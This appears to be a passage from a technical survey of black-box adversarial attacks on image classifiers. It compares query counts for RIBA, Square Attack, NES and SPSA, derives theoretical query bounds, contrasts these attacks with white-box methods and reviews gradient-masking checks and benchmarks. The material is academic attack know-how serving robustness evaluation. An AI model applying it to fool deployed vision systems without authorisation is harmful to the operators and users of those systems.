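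*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) presents RIBA, an attack that trains two models from scratch for every image. The critic, a network with one hidden layer of six units, predicts a perturbation's reward, which is the negative of the margin loss in log-probabilities. The actor is a Gaussian distribution over perturbations, with a mean and a width for each of 3,072 values. RIBA samples one perturbation from the actor, queries the classifier with it and stores the result. It then updates the critic 40 times on the stored results and the actor 120 times against the critic, without further queries.

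Reinforcement learning normally deals with a sequence of states, but in RIBA the image never changes and every episode lasts one step. In effect, RIBA does Bayesian optimisation with a small network as the predictor and a trained distribution in place of the acquisition rule. The critic often has only a few dozen measurements for fitting about 18,000 weights, but its predictions just need to be good enough to move the actor in a useful direction.

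Krone and colleagues compared RIBA with Square Attack at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.05 on ImageNet. The vision transformer is ViT-B/16. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean and median number of queries.

| Attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Inception v3 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100%; 147; 67 | 99.6%; 221; 31 | 99.9%; 204; 102 |
| RIBA | 100%; 107; 50 | 99.2%; 239; 66 | 100%; 311; 79 |

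RIBA's one clear win over Square Attack is on the network for which Krone and colleagues tuned RIBA's settings, while Square Attack ran with its suggested settings. On the vision transformer, RIBA's median query count is lower than Square Attack's, but its mean is 52% higher. On the hardest 5% of Inception v3 images, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries to Square Attack's 2,779, but it failed on twice as many images overall. Against a strongly robust CIFAR-10 network, RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 images, the same share as white-box PGD. With so few images, their true success rates could still differ by several percentage points.

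The choice of reward affected the query count more than the amount of training. Removing the logarithms from the reward raised the mean on 200 CIFAR-10 images from 107 queries to 579, while cutting the actor's updates from 120 to 20 per query raised it only to 120.

RIBA can also send several perturbations at once. With batches of 8, it needed 24 batches instead of 107 single queries, which saves waiting time but uses up to 192 queries. NES and N Attack also send their samples in batches, although Krone and colleagues call this ability unique to RIBA.

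### Costs outside the query count

For each CIFAR-10 image, RIBA uses 107 queries and about 17,000 network updates on the attacker's own machine. It uses 40 fewer queries than Square Attack, which saves about ten cents at the Clarifai price quoted earlier. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether the attacker is short of money, queries or time.

N Attack can take its starting point from an optional network, which cut the time to attack an ImageNet image from 71 seconds to 48. A white-box attack took 4 seconds. To train the network, Li and colleagues first ran N Attack on many training images. If an attacker can run N Attack only on the target model, the queries used for training also count towards the attack's total.

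A trained generator takes less computation per attack if the attacker can reuse it often. Dolatabadi and colleagues train one flow per data set and use it against every classifier for that data. Their results hardly changed when the flow and the classifier were trained on different images, so the attacker doesn't need the target's training set. TREMBA, CGAttack and DifAttack can also spread their training over many images, but they need surrogates that resemble the target. The diffusion attack starts from a public model, but for every image it has to reverse the denoising and tune an embedding so that the model can rebuild the image. It then has to decode a latent for each query.

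## Upper and lower bounds on the number of queries

The query counts in the previous sections were measured on particular networks, but theorists have also tried to derive such counts mathematically. An upper bound is a number of queries within which some method is guaranteed to succeed. A lower bound is a number below which no method can succeed on every problem of a given kind.

### The cost of not seeing the gradient

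Suppose a descent method estimates the gradient g from one Gaussian direction u as ĝ = (u · g)u and moves the image by −τĝ, where τ is a small positive number. To first order, this lowers the loss by τ‖g‖² on average, but curvature can add back up to (A/2)τ² · E‖ĝ‖², where A is again the most the gradient can change per unit of distance. Nesterov proves that E‖ĝ‖² is at most (d + 4)‖g‖², whereas it would be ‖g‖² with the exact gradient. The τ with the best guarantee is therefore d + 4 times smaller than for gradient descent, and so is the guaranteed drop in the loss per step.

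The same factor appears in the number of steps a method needs. In the table, R is the distance from the starting point to the minimum, G is the maximum length of the gradient, D is the gap between the starting loss and its minimum, and a is the target accuracy. All entries omit constant factors.

| Loss | Goal | Steps with gradients | Steps with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, convex | loss within a of the minimum | AR²/a | d · AR²/a |
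| Smooth, convex, accelerated method | loss within a of the minimum | √(AR²/a) | d · √(AR²/a) |
| Convex with kinks | loss within a of the minimum | G²R²/a² | d² · G²R²/a² |
| Smooth, not convex | gradient shorter than a | AD/a² | d · AD/a² |

The factor d also shows up in practice. Nesterov ran both methods on a quadratic function that is hard for gradient descent. To reach the finest accuracy listed for the simple methods, gradient descent took 7,654 steps and the random method took about 31,000d, or roughly 4d times as many. The extra factor of four probably comes from his cautious choice of τ.

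These guarantees become useful only after far too many queries for an attack. Nesterov's bound for smooth convex losses limits the average gap over T steps to 4(d + 4)AR²/T, plus a term that vanishes as μ shrinks. Smoothness alone limits the gap at the starting point to AR²/2, so Nesterov's bound improves on this only after 8(d + 4) steps. For Inception v3, that is 2.1 million steps, or 4.3 million queries.

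Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, asked whether a better method could avoid the factor. In their setting, the loss is an average over random samples, and in each round the method queries the loss at two points on the same sample. After k rounds, a method that uses gradients has an error of about GR/√k, while their two-point method has an error of about GR√(d/k), so it needs about d times as many rounds for the same accuracy. For losses with kinks, they lowered Nesterov's d² to d log d by also moving the centre point at random, so that the two query points rarely fall on opposite sides of a kink.

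They then proved that no method can do much better. If the allowed set is a ball of radius R, every method has some problem on which its expected error is at least

(GR/24) · min(1, √(d/k))

The worst-case problems are linear, so the factor does not come from curvature. The lower bound stays at GR/24 while k is below d, so no method can guarantee a smaller error in fewer than d rounds.

With m directions per round instead of one, the error bound becomes about GR√((1 + d/m)/k). For a fixed total number of directions, this bound barely changes with m as long as m is far below d. For Inception v3, using 1,000 directions per round instead of one raises it by 0.2%. Real attacks are more sensitive to m, as the tuning of NES showed.

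For general convex losses, the number of rounds grows with d² instead of d if the method sees only one loss value per sample. This happens when a service adds fresh noise to every answer, because no two queries share the same noise. The lower bound relies on random samples that hide the average loss, so it does not apply to a service that returns exact scores, where d + 1 queries determine a linear loss.

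### A linear classifier worked out

The linear case with exact scores is simple enough to solve. Suppose the margin loss is L(x + δ) = L(x) + g · δ. The decision boundary then lies at distance r = L(x)/‖g‖₂ from the image. An attacker who moves a distance ε against an estimated gradient lowers the loss by ε‖g‖₂ times the cosine between the estimate and g. The attack succeeds when

cosine > r/ε

Since q random perpendicular directions give a cosine of about √(q/d), the attacker needs about

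q = d(r/ε)²

For a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072. If the boundary lies at r = 0.2ε, the attacker needs 0.04 × 3,072 ≈ 123 directions, or 124 queries with one-sided differences. With 123 directions the attack succeeds about half the time, because the squared cosine varies by about 12% from one random draw to the next. With 158 directions it succeeds about 98% of the time.

An attacker with no prior knowledge of g can't do much better, for the reason given under bandit attacks. Choosing each direction based on earlier answers doesn't help either, because the unprobed part of g is equally likely to point in any direction within the remaining space.

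| r/ε | Directions, d = 3,072 | Directions, d = 268,203 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1–2 | 107 |
| 0.1 | 31 | 2,682 |
| 0.2 | 123 | 10,728 |
| 0.5 | 768 | 67,051 |
| 0.9 | 2,488 | 217,244 |

Robust models take more queries to attack because adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the images. Doubling the distance r from an image to the boundary quadruples the number of directions a score-based attacker needs. No attacker can succeed on an image whose r exceeds the perturbation limit ε. If r is just below ε, one white-box step still succeeds, but a score-based attacker first has to estimate almost the whole gradient.

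Shrinking ε has the same effect as moving the boundary away, so results for Square Attack provide a rough check of the square law. Reducing ε on ResNet-50 from 0.05 to 4/255, a factor of 3.19, should require about 10.2 times as many queries under this law. The measured mean rose about ninefold. The test used the ℓ∞ norm, under which a sign step follows the same square law with a different constant.

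Mean query counts published for robust models partly hide the effect of distance to the decision boundary, because they cover only images on which the attacks succeeded. In the AdvFlow experiments, SimBA's mean only doubled and N Attack's nearly quadrupled on the robust CIFAR-10 network. The robust means cover at most 35.5% of the images, presumably those closest to the boundary. AdvFlow's mean fell by more than half, so distance to the boundary is not the only influence on query counts.

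### How much the attacker has to find out

The optimisation bounds concern one image and one loss function. Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, instead ask how much an attacker must learn about a classifier before attacking any image. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the training algorithm, but not the training set. Each query returns only one of two labels. After the last query, the attacker must commit to a function p that moves every possible input by at most ε in ℓ2 norm.

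The white-box benchmark is the adversarial risk, the probability that a random input has a misclassified point within distance ε of it. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker achieve at least half of that risk for at least 99% of training sets.

Their lower bound follows from counting. With q yes-or-no answers, an attacker can end in at most 2^q different states, each with its own function p. Let P be the largest share of possible training sets for which any single p reaches half the adversarial risk. All the states together then cover at most a share 2^q · P of the training sets. If the attacker may fail with probability κ, this share has to be at least 1 − κ, so

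q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P)

Głuch and Urbanke phrase the argument in terms of entropy, the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify a random outcome. If training can produce many very different decision boundaries, no single p works for many of them, and the attacker needs more queries. If the best p works for one training set in a million and κ = 0.01, the attacker needs at least 20 queries.

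A clear example is the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the label of the closest training point. The data lie on two parallel line segments in the plane, one for each class, each of length m and a distance z apart. The training set has 2m random points. A point on the lower segment gets the wrong label when a training point on the upper segment is closer than any on its own. This requires a gap of more than 2z between neighbouring training points on the lower segment. If the attacker may move the point by z/10 towards the upper segment, a gap of about 1.8z can be enough.

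The attacker can't predict distant gaps from the gaps in one part of the segment, so it has to search the whole segment. Głuch and Urbanke prove that getting within a z-dependent margin of the white-box result takes a number of queries proportional to m. If the learner fits a straight line to the same data, the attacker can find two points on the line with two binary searches, so the number of queries doesn't depend on m.

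They also derive a lower bound that grows with the classifier's accuracy. If a classifier errs on a share e of clean inputs and is vulnerable on a share v, the attacker needs at least log₂(v/(3Ce)) queries, where Ce is the largest probability, over training sets, of an error at any single point within ε of the data. Earlier work estimated e at 10⁻²⁰ for a small network on a synthetic task, with half the inputs vulnerable. With C = 1, the bound would be 64 queries for that network and 0.7 for a classifier that errs on 20% of clean inputs and is vulnerable on all of them.

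### Perfect attackers and certifiers

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies a "perfect" adversary, which is given a set of points and must use only labels to find an adversarial example for every point that has one. The paper also studies a certifier, a third party who uses queries to estimate how often a classifier is vulnerable.

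The number of queries needed depends heavily on the geometry of the allowed perturbations. Suppose a classifier splits the plane with a straight line and each point can move by at most 1 in the ℓ1 norm, so the allowed points form a diamond. Any line that cuts the diamond separates at least one corner from the center, so querying the original point and the four corners is enough to determine whether an adversarial example exists. In the ℓ2 norm, the allowed points form a disc, and no finite number of queries is enough, because a line can always cut off a sliver that contains none of the queried points.

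A certifier that is allowed to confuse a radius of 1 with a radius of 1 + γ can query the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles. This takes on the order of 1/√γ queries per point, and 23 are enough for γ = 0.01. Even with this relaxation, certification fails for classifiers that label a single point differently from all others, because no finite set of queries is guaranteed to include that point.

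The corner argument also shows how many label queries certification can require in higher dimensions. An ℓ1 ball in 3,072 dimensions has 6,144 corners, but an ℓ∞ box has 2^3,072. A flat boundary can separate any single corner from the rest, so a certifier who sees only labels and fixes all queries in advance would have to check every corner. By contrast, an attacker who sees the exact scores of a linear classifier needs 3,073 queries to determine it completely.

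Ashtiani and colleagues relate the number of queries an attack needs to the amount of data robust learning needs. Suppose a perfect adversary needs only a constant number of queries per point, all within the allowed perturbations. A learner can then run this adversary on its training points and add the queried points to the training set. A classifier that labels this larger set correctly is robust on the original points. Robust learning therefore needs little more data than ordinary learning, provided that some classifier in the class is perfectly robust and that a few examples are enough to reconstruct a classifier from the class. If robust learning needs far more data under these conditions, no such adversary exists. The theorem does not rule out an attack that misses 1% of the vulnerable points, because a perfect adversary must miss none.

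### Why measured counts differ

None of these results gives a useful lower bound for a trained image classifier. The guarantees for descent assume a worst-case function, and most also assume convexity. Most of them are for reaching the minimum, but an attack can stop as soon as the margin loss falls below zero.

The linear formula comes closest to the measurements. In the ZOO experiments, the white-box Carlini–Wagner attack fooled Inception v3 with a mean ℓ2 change of 0.37. With r = 0.37 and an ℓ2 limit of ε = 5, the formula gives about 1,470 directions. Under that limit, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries in successful attacks and NES averaged 2,938. With the same r and an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 86 directions if the gradient's entries are similar in size. Square Attack averaged 197 queries under this limit and NES averaged 1,735.

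The formula gives a plausible order of magnitude, but it depends only on d, r and ε, so it can't explain a ninefold difference between two attacks on the same network. Attacks can succeed with fewer queries than random orientation would allow, because neighbouring slopes tend to agree. They can also need more queries than the formula predicts, because curvature makes old measurements inaccurate and an attack that replaces its estimate at every step measures the same information repeatedly. Using the mean distance in the formula also underestimates the mean number of queries, because that number grows with the square of r and a few distant images dominate the mean.

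In their entropy bound, Głuch and Urbanke count queries once for the whole data distribution, whereas attack papers count them for each image. Their attacker also gets one bit per query. A list of 1,000 scores with six decimals can carry up to about 20,000 bits, and with that many bits per query the counting argument gives a bound smaller by the same factor.

Transfer attacks weaken the bound even for labels, because a single p can work against many classifiers. The transfer attack of Yang and colleagues fooled ResNet-50 on more than half of the images without any queries, so its success rate was at least half that of any white-box attack. Its surrogate was trained on the same ImageNet photographs as the target, which the definition forbids. But if surrogates trained on other photographs did as well against nearly every version of the target, the target's query complexity would be zero.

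## Comparison with white-box attacks

Under the linear formula in the previous section, one white-box step can achieve as much as probing about d(r/ε)² directions. Real networks are not linear, and white-box attacks also need many steps, so measuring the disadvantage of lacking the gradient requires running both kinds of attack on the same model at the same ε. On small images the gap can be slight. ZOO nearly matched the Carlini–Wagner attack there, and GreedyPixel's reported success rates also come close to white-box ones. The gap is usually wider on large images and robust models. Score-based attacks sometimes do better than white-box ones, usually because something went wrong with the white-box attack.

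### What a gradient costs

A white-box attacker gets the exact gradient from one forward pass through the network, which computes the scores, and one backward pass, which computes the slope for every input value. If the two passes take about the same compute, 100 steps of PGD take as much as 200 forward passes, whatever the image size. A score-based attacker would need 614,400 queries on CIFAR-10 and almost 54 million on Inception v3 to estimate the same 100 gradients with two-sided differences.

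When researchers test their own model, these passes take only computing time, so hundreds of thousands of queries are feasible. Most of the comparisons below use score-based attacks this way, to check a model that the researchers could also attack with its gradient.

### Simultaneous perturbation, 2018

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, asked whether recent defences had removed adversarial examples or only made them harder to find. They defined a model's obscurity to an attack as the average loss at the worst image in each ε-ball, minus the average loss that the attack reaches. The worst-case loss can't be computed exactly, but substituting the average loss from a stronger attack gives a lower bound on the difference.

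Uesato and colleagues' stronger attack was often SPSA, Spall's method of shifting all input values at once, each randomly up or down. They averaged the gradient estimates over a batch, passed the result to Adam and minimised the margin between logits. SPSA needs only the output of the whole system, so it also works when part of the system has no usable gradient. The table shows the accuracy of five defended classifiers, first against the attack in the earlier evaluation and then against the attack Uesato and colleagues chose.

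| Defence | Data and ε | Earlier attack | New attack | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression of the input | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD through the whole system |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | about 1% | gradients averaged over random draws |
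| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

PixelDefend uses a generative model to shift each image towards more typical ones before classifying it. This shift is itself an optimisation with many steps, and gradients vanish when backpropagated through them. The earlier 75% figure came from a one-step transfer attack, which SPSA easily beat. Uesato and colleagues could test only 100 images, and they suspected that a longer search would find more adversarial examples.

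The gradient was available in two of the five rows of the table. The original evaluation of the denoising network used adversarial examples made for the classifier without the denoiser, and ordinary PGD on the denoiser and classifier together reduced accuracy to zero. The table therefore mostly shows failures of transfer attacks, and SPSA was essential only where the gradient was missing or useless.

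Adversarial training remained effective against SPSA, which did slightly worse than PGD and succeeded where PGD failed on only two of 1,000 images. Lacking the gradient was not much of a handicap for SPSA here, because it used batches of 8,192 for up to 100 steps, or at least 819,200 evaluations for an image it failed to fool. A complete set of two-sided differences on CIFAR-10 takes 6,144 queries. If the batch size counts queries, each estimate had an expected cosine similarity of about 0.76 with the true gradient.

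On ImageNet the attack needs far more queries. Uesato and colleagues compared three score-based attacks on an undefended ResNet-50 with 75% clean accuracy, using 100 images, ε = 2/255 and at most 300 steps. These are the accuracies that remained:

| Batch size | SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 22% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

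The results of SPSA and NES differ by at most one image. ZOO, which ran without its importance sampling or smaller search space, does much worse, as expected when comparing coordinate probes with dense ones under an ℓ∞ limit. Even the dense attacks needed up to 614,400 evaluations per image to reduce accuracy to 2% on a network with no defence. Uesato and colleagues conclude that gradient-free optimisers are orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones. Because adversarial training needs a new attack at every training step, they consider it impractical for models without usable gradients.

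### Square Attack against PGD, 2019

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on two robust MNIST models that other researchers had attacked for years, mainly with white-box methods and no limit on computation. At ε = 0.3, Square Attack reduced robust accuracy to 88.25% on the first model, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box result, and to 92.58% on the second, compared with 93.33%. It used 50 runs of 20,000 queries, up to a million queries per image. Its three-point lead over SignHunter on the first model is partly due to this budget, since SignHunter had only 5,000 queries.

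They then attacked robust MNIST models under the ℓ2 norm, although the models had been trained against ℓ∞ attacks. Gradient masking makes PGD unreliable in this setting. The table gives the robust accuracy against PGD with one random start, PGD with 100 random starts, and three score-based attacks with 10,000 queries each.

| ℓ2 limit | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 100 starts | Bandit | SimBA | Square Attack |
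|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 80.1% | 87.6% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 32.4% | 75.8% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 12.7% | 12.5% | 58.1% | 0.6% |

The bandit attack, which uses small probes, performs about as badly as PGD with many starts, or worse. SimBA's small steps don't help either. The advantage comes from Square Attack's large moves, since lacking access to the gradient doesn't help by itself.

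On MNIST, Square Attack roughly matched PGD with many random starts, using less computation, against logit squeezing and clean logit pairing, two defences that penalise large or dissimilar logits. One run of PGD left these models with 70.6% and 62.4% accuracy respectively. PGD with 10,000 random starts reduced this to 5.0% and 4.1%, while a single run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries reduced it to 2.6% and 6.1%. On the CIFAR-10 versions, at ε = 16/255, PGD with 100 random starts was stronger than Square Attack against both defences, leaving the logit squeezing model with 1.7% accuracy compared with 7.2% for Square Attack.

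### The black-box member of AutoAttack, 2020

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, using a rescaled margin loss. FAB, which also needs the gradient, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. Square Attack is the only black-box attack of the four and has one run of 5,000 queries.

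Each attack was run separately on 49 models from recent defence papers. The table shows results for five of these models, all adversarially trained. The last column gives the number of images on which Square Attack fooled the model, divided by the number on which the best gradient attack did.

| Data | d | Norm and ε | Clean accuracy | After best gradient attack | After Square Attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
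| MNIST | 784 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 98.5% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 125% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.0% | 49.3% | 58.1% | 77% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 63.4% | 27.7% | 46.8% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 90.8% | 69.2% | 80.9% | 46% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | ℓ2, 3 | 55.3% | 28.3% | 46.6% | 32% |

Under each norm, the ratio falls as image size increases. With 5,000 queries, the attacker has 6.4 queries per input value on MNIST, 1.6 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on ImageNet. The limits and networks also differ between datasets, so image size is probably not the only cause.

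Square Attack may fool only images that the gradient attacks also fool, so its success rate alone doesn't show how much it adds to them. On the 15 most robust of the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255, Square Attack on its own left robust accuracy 6 to 14 percentage points higher than the best gradient attack did. Adding the other three attacks, including Square Attack, to the best one lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points, so Square Attack can't have contributed more than that.

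*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) measured Square Attack's contribution to AutoAttack on a public leaderboard of robust models. AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones, with Square Attack last. The software prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points. When the paper was written, only one of the 101 entries on the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 leaderboards carried the warning.

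Those entries are a favourable selection, because RobustBench excludes models whose gradients are zero, models with random components and models that run an optimisation to classify an image. A black-box attack might add most on these excluded models. The check also takes a lot of computation, because an image that is never misclassified uses all 5,000 queries, compared with about 2,000 forward and backward passes for the two versions of APGD combined.

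### Why a win for the black-box attack is a warning

An attacker with white-box access can run any score-based attack and also use the gradient, so the best white-box attack is never weaker than the best score-based one. Robust accuracy measured with any attack is only an upper bound on the true value, since it counts every image on which the attack failed as robust. If Square Attack succeeds on images where PGD failed, the robust accuracy measured with PGD was too high, and there is no reason to think that Square Attack found every adversarial example that PGD missed.

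Sometimes a white-box attack does worse than a black-box attack only because its compute budget is too small. On the MNIST model in the table above, AutoAttack's gradient attacks reduced accuracy to 90.6% and Square Attack reduced it to 88.6%, but longer white-box attacks had already reduced it to 88.13%.

Often the fault is the loss. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ_{k ≠ y} p_k∇z_k

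where z_k is the logit of class k. When the network gives the true class a probability that rounds to 1, every term vanishes, and PGD stands still. A designer can cause this, deliberately or not, by multiplying all the logits by a large constant, which changes none of the network's decisions. On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% clean accuracy, APGD with cross-entropy left 79.7%, Square Attack left 48.0%, and APGD with the rescaled margin loss left 41.2%. That loss divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, so the constant cancels. Square Attack escapes the problem only if it can read a margin that has not rounded to 1 as well.

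In Croce and Hein's tests of 28 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞, APGD with cross-entropy overestimated robustness whenever Square Attack beat it, but also on some models where Square Attack was weaker. Square Attack beat APGD on seven models, and on all seven the robust accuracy measured with APGD was at least 13 points higher than with AutoAttack. On two other models, APGD's figures were 22 and 30 points too high, even though Square Attack was weaker still.

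Square Attack beat the margin version of APGD on only one of the 28 models, the one that RobustBench flagged. The model's designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. The best gradient attack reduced this to 32.3%, Square Attack to 20.4%, and the four attacks together to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues then reduced it to 7.4% by running Square Attack 30 times instead of once. The flag was therefore justified, and even the 18.5% estimate was more than twice too high.

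### Why a failure proves little

Square Attack can fail badly on models with almost no robustness. On a CIFAR-10 model with 93.8% clean accuracy, it reduced accuracy only to 71.4%, while APGD reduced it to 0.5%. On another model, both Square Attack and APGD with cross-entropy overestimated robustness. Accuracy was 35.8% under Square Attack and 89.5% under APGD with cross-entropy, but zero under APGD with the margin loss.

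Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, deliberately produced an extreme case. They put a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier and trained only the denoiser, on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch at a very small learning rate. The denoiser barely changes the image, so the full system should be about as vulnerable to attack as the classifier alone. They tested this by making adversarial examples for the classifier alone and passing them to the full system. The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255, with a classifier adversarially trained at ε = 2/255. The second row is an ensemble that answers each query with one of three such systems, chosen at random.

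| System | Clean | After gradient attacks | After Square Attack as well | Transfer from bare classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random ensemble | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

On the single system, Square Attack lowers accuracy by a further 51 points after the gradient attacks, which clearly shows gradient masking. The resulting accuracy still overstates robustness by at least 26 points. On the ensemble, Square Attack lowers accuracy by only a further 1.6 points, which would leave an incautious researcher with a near-record result. When AutoAttack detects a randomized model, it recommends its version without Square Attack.

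Randomness can defeat Square Attack even without masking. An undefended ResNet-18 kept 1% accuracy under Square Attack and 0% under PGD, while a random ensemble of three such networks kept 76% and 2%. A likely reason is that once the weakest of the three networks has set the lowest loss so far, Square Attack may reject later proposals that improve the image. Croce and Hein averaged 20 forward passes per proposal to counter the randomness, but one randomised CIFAR-10 model with 82.4% clean accuracy still kept 78.6% under Square Attack, compared with 48.8% under APGD.

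For comparison, Boytsov and colleagues also attacked a model without gradient masking, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with 76% clean accuracy. PGD with finite-difference gradients reduced its accuracy to 62%, and ordinary PGD reduced it to 53%. Part of the gap comes from the attack budgets, because the finite-difference version used 10 steps and one start while ordinary PGD used 50 steps and five starts.

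### Masking checks from 2022 to 2026

Many defence papers now include a score-based attack to check for obscured gradients. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) compares training methods that give more weight to some images than to others. Several of these methods improved accuracy under gradient attacks but tended not to under SPSA, a score-based attack, and the paper concludes that the apparent gains came from obscured gradients. This inference is reasonable, though SPSA is weak enough that a small but real gain could also disappear.

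White-box results can also be checked without a black-box attack by raising ε until the attacker can reach any image, where robust accuracy should be zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) applies this check to ResNet-20 networks. With the cross-entropy loss, the networks kept some accuracy under every iterative gradient attack even at ε = 255/255, and 16% under one of them. The paper addressed this by refining APGD rather than adding queries. Boytsov and colleagues' front-end models failed the same test.

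For ordinary adversarial training, the 2020 order still holds. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports results for each attack in AutoAttack on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, and Square Attack is the weakest of the four. The paper cites two results as evidence against gradient masking: Square Attack's weakness and the continued fall in accuracy as PGD takes more steps.

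*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a case in which Square Attack did not reveal that gradient attacks had missed adversarial examples. The paper tests a CIFAR-10 model with 86.8% clean accuracy and no adversarial training. Accuracy was 81.8% under Square Attack and 76.6% under the version of AutoAttack for random models, so the white-box attack was stronger, as expected. But adversarial examples made on a separate ResNet-50 lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did. The paper therefore does not treat AutoAttack's figure as the worst case.

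Researchers also cut the budget. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) relies on AutoAttack to rule out masking but gives Square Attack 2,000 queries instead of 5,000, and the gradient attacks 10 steps instead of 100. In the tests by Yatsura and colleagues described earlier, halving the 5,000 queries made Square Attack with AutoAttack's schedule three percentage points weaker on one robust classifier. A loss of that size hardly matters when masking is severe, but it could hide a mild case.

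*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), an audit of models with a quantum form of attention, compares losses instead of accuracies. If SPSA's loss on an image exceeds PGD's by more than 10⁻⁶, the audit does not allow a claim of robustness for that model. This test is stricter because it can detect a poor gradient attack even when neither attack changes the label. All 50 combinations of model and random seed passed, but the audit checked only one image for each.

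## Comparative tests on newer models and noisy scores, 2021 to 2026

Most published query counts come from papers that introduce one of the attacks they compare. Researchers tend to tune their own attack carefully and run the others with default settings, as happened with the bandit attack and P-RGF. A benchmark that runs every attack under the same protocol removes part of this bias. RobustBench provides a shared protocol for testing defences, and *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) provides one for black-box attacks.

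### One protocol for 29 attacks

The benchmark covers 30 transfer attacks and 29 query-based attacks, of which 16 use scores and 13 use only labels. Zheng and colleagues ran the query-based attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class. They limited perturbations to 0.03 in ℓ∞ and 3 in ℓ2, and allowed 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. Targeted attacks aimed for the class with the median logit. They used the settings recommended in each attack's own paper, or searched for suitable ones if the paper gave none.

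| Kind of attack | Attacks tested | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | SimBA, parsimonious, Square, PPBA, BABIES | Square Attack |
| Gradient estimation | NES, bandit, ZO-signSGD, SignHunter, AdvFlow, NP-Attack | SignHunter |
| With a surrogate | subspace, P-RGF, BASES, CGAttack, MCG | MCG, with P-RGF close behind |

In the benchmark's tests on an ImageNet ResNet-50, MCG ranked first overall in both untargeted and targeted attacks. MCG uses surrogate models and information from attacks on other images. Square Attack ranked first only among random-search attacks, although Fu and colleagues cite the benchmark as naming it the strongest score-based attack.

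The advantage of surrogates dates back to at least 2019, when P-RGF and the subspace attack appeared. Zheng and colleagues credit surrogates for the simultaneous improvement in success rates and query counts, but they date that improvement to 2022.

The benchmark also ran the attacks on five different random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, and their success rates, mean query counts and order barely changed. This is expected for success rates, whose standard deviation over 1,000 independent images is at most 1.6 percentage points. The choice of images therefore probably explains little of the larger gaps between papers' results. However, a gap of one or two points in success rate is too small to rank two attacks.

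Query counts for single images vary far more, and some images resist every attack. Plots of the decision boundaries around a few images showed that the hard ones lay far from any boundary, as the linear formula for query counts would predict.

### Which rankings hold up

*Random Logit Scaling* provides a partial check because it uses the benchmark's code but different settings. The table gives the mean number of queries for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on three undefended networks. Every attack succeeded on at least 99.6% of the images, so the means are comparable.

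| Network | ε | Square Attack | SignHunter | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 115 | 213 | 213 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 20 | 118 | 62 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 261 | 274 | 338 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 38 | 92 | 86 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.05 | 74 | 314 | 428 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | 20 | 251 | 207 |

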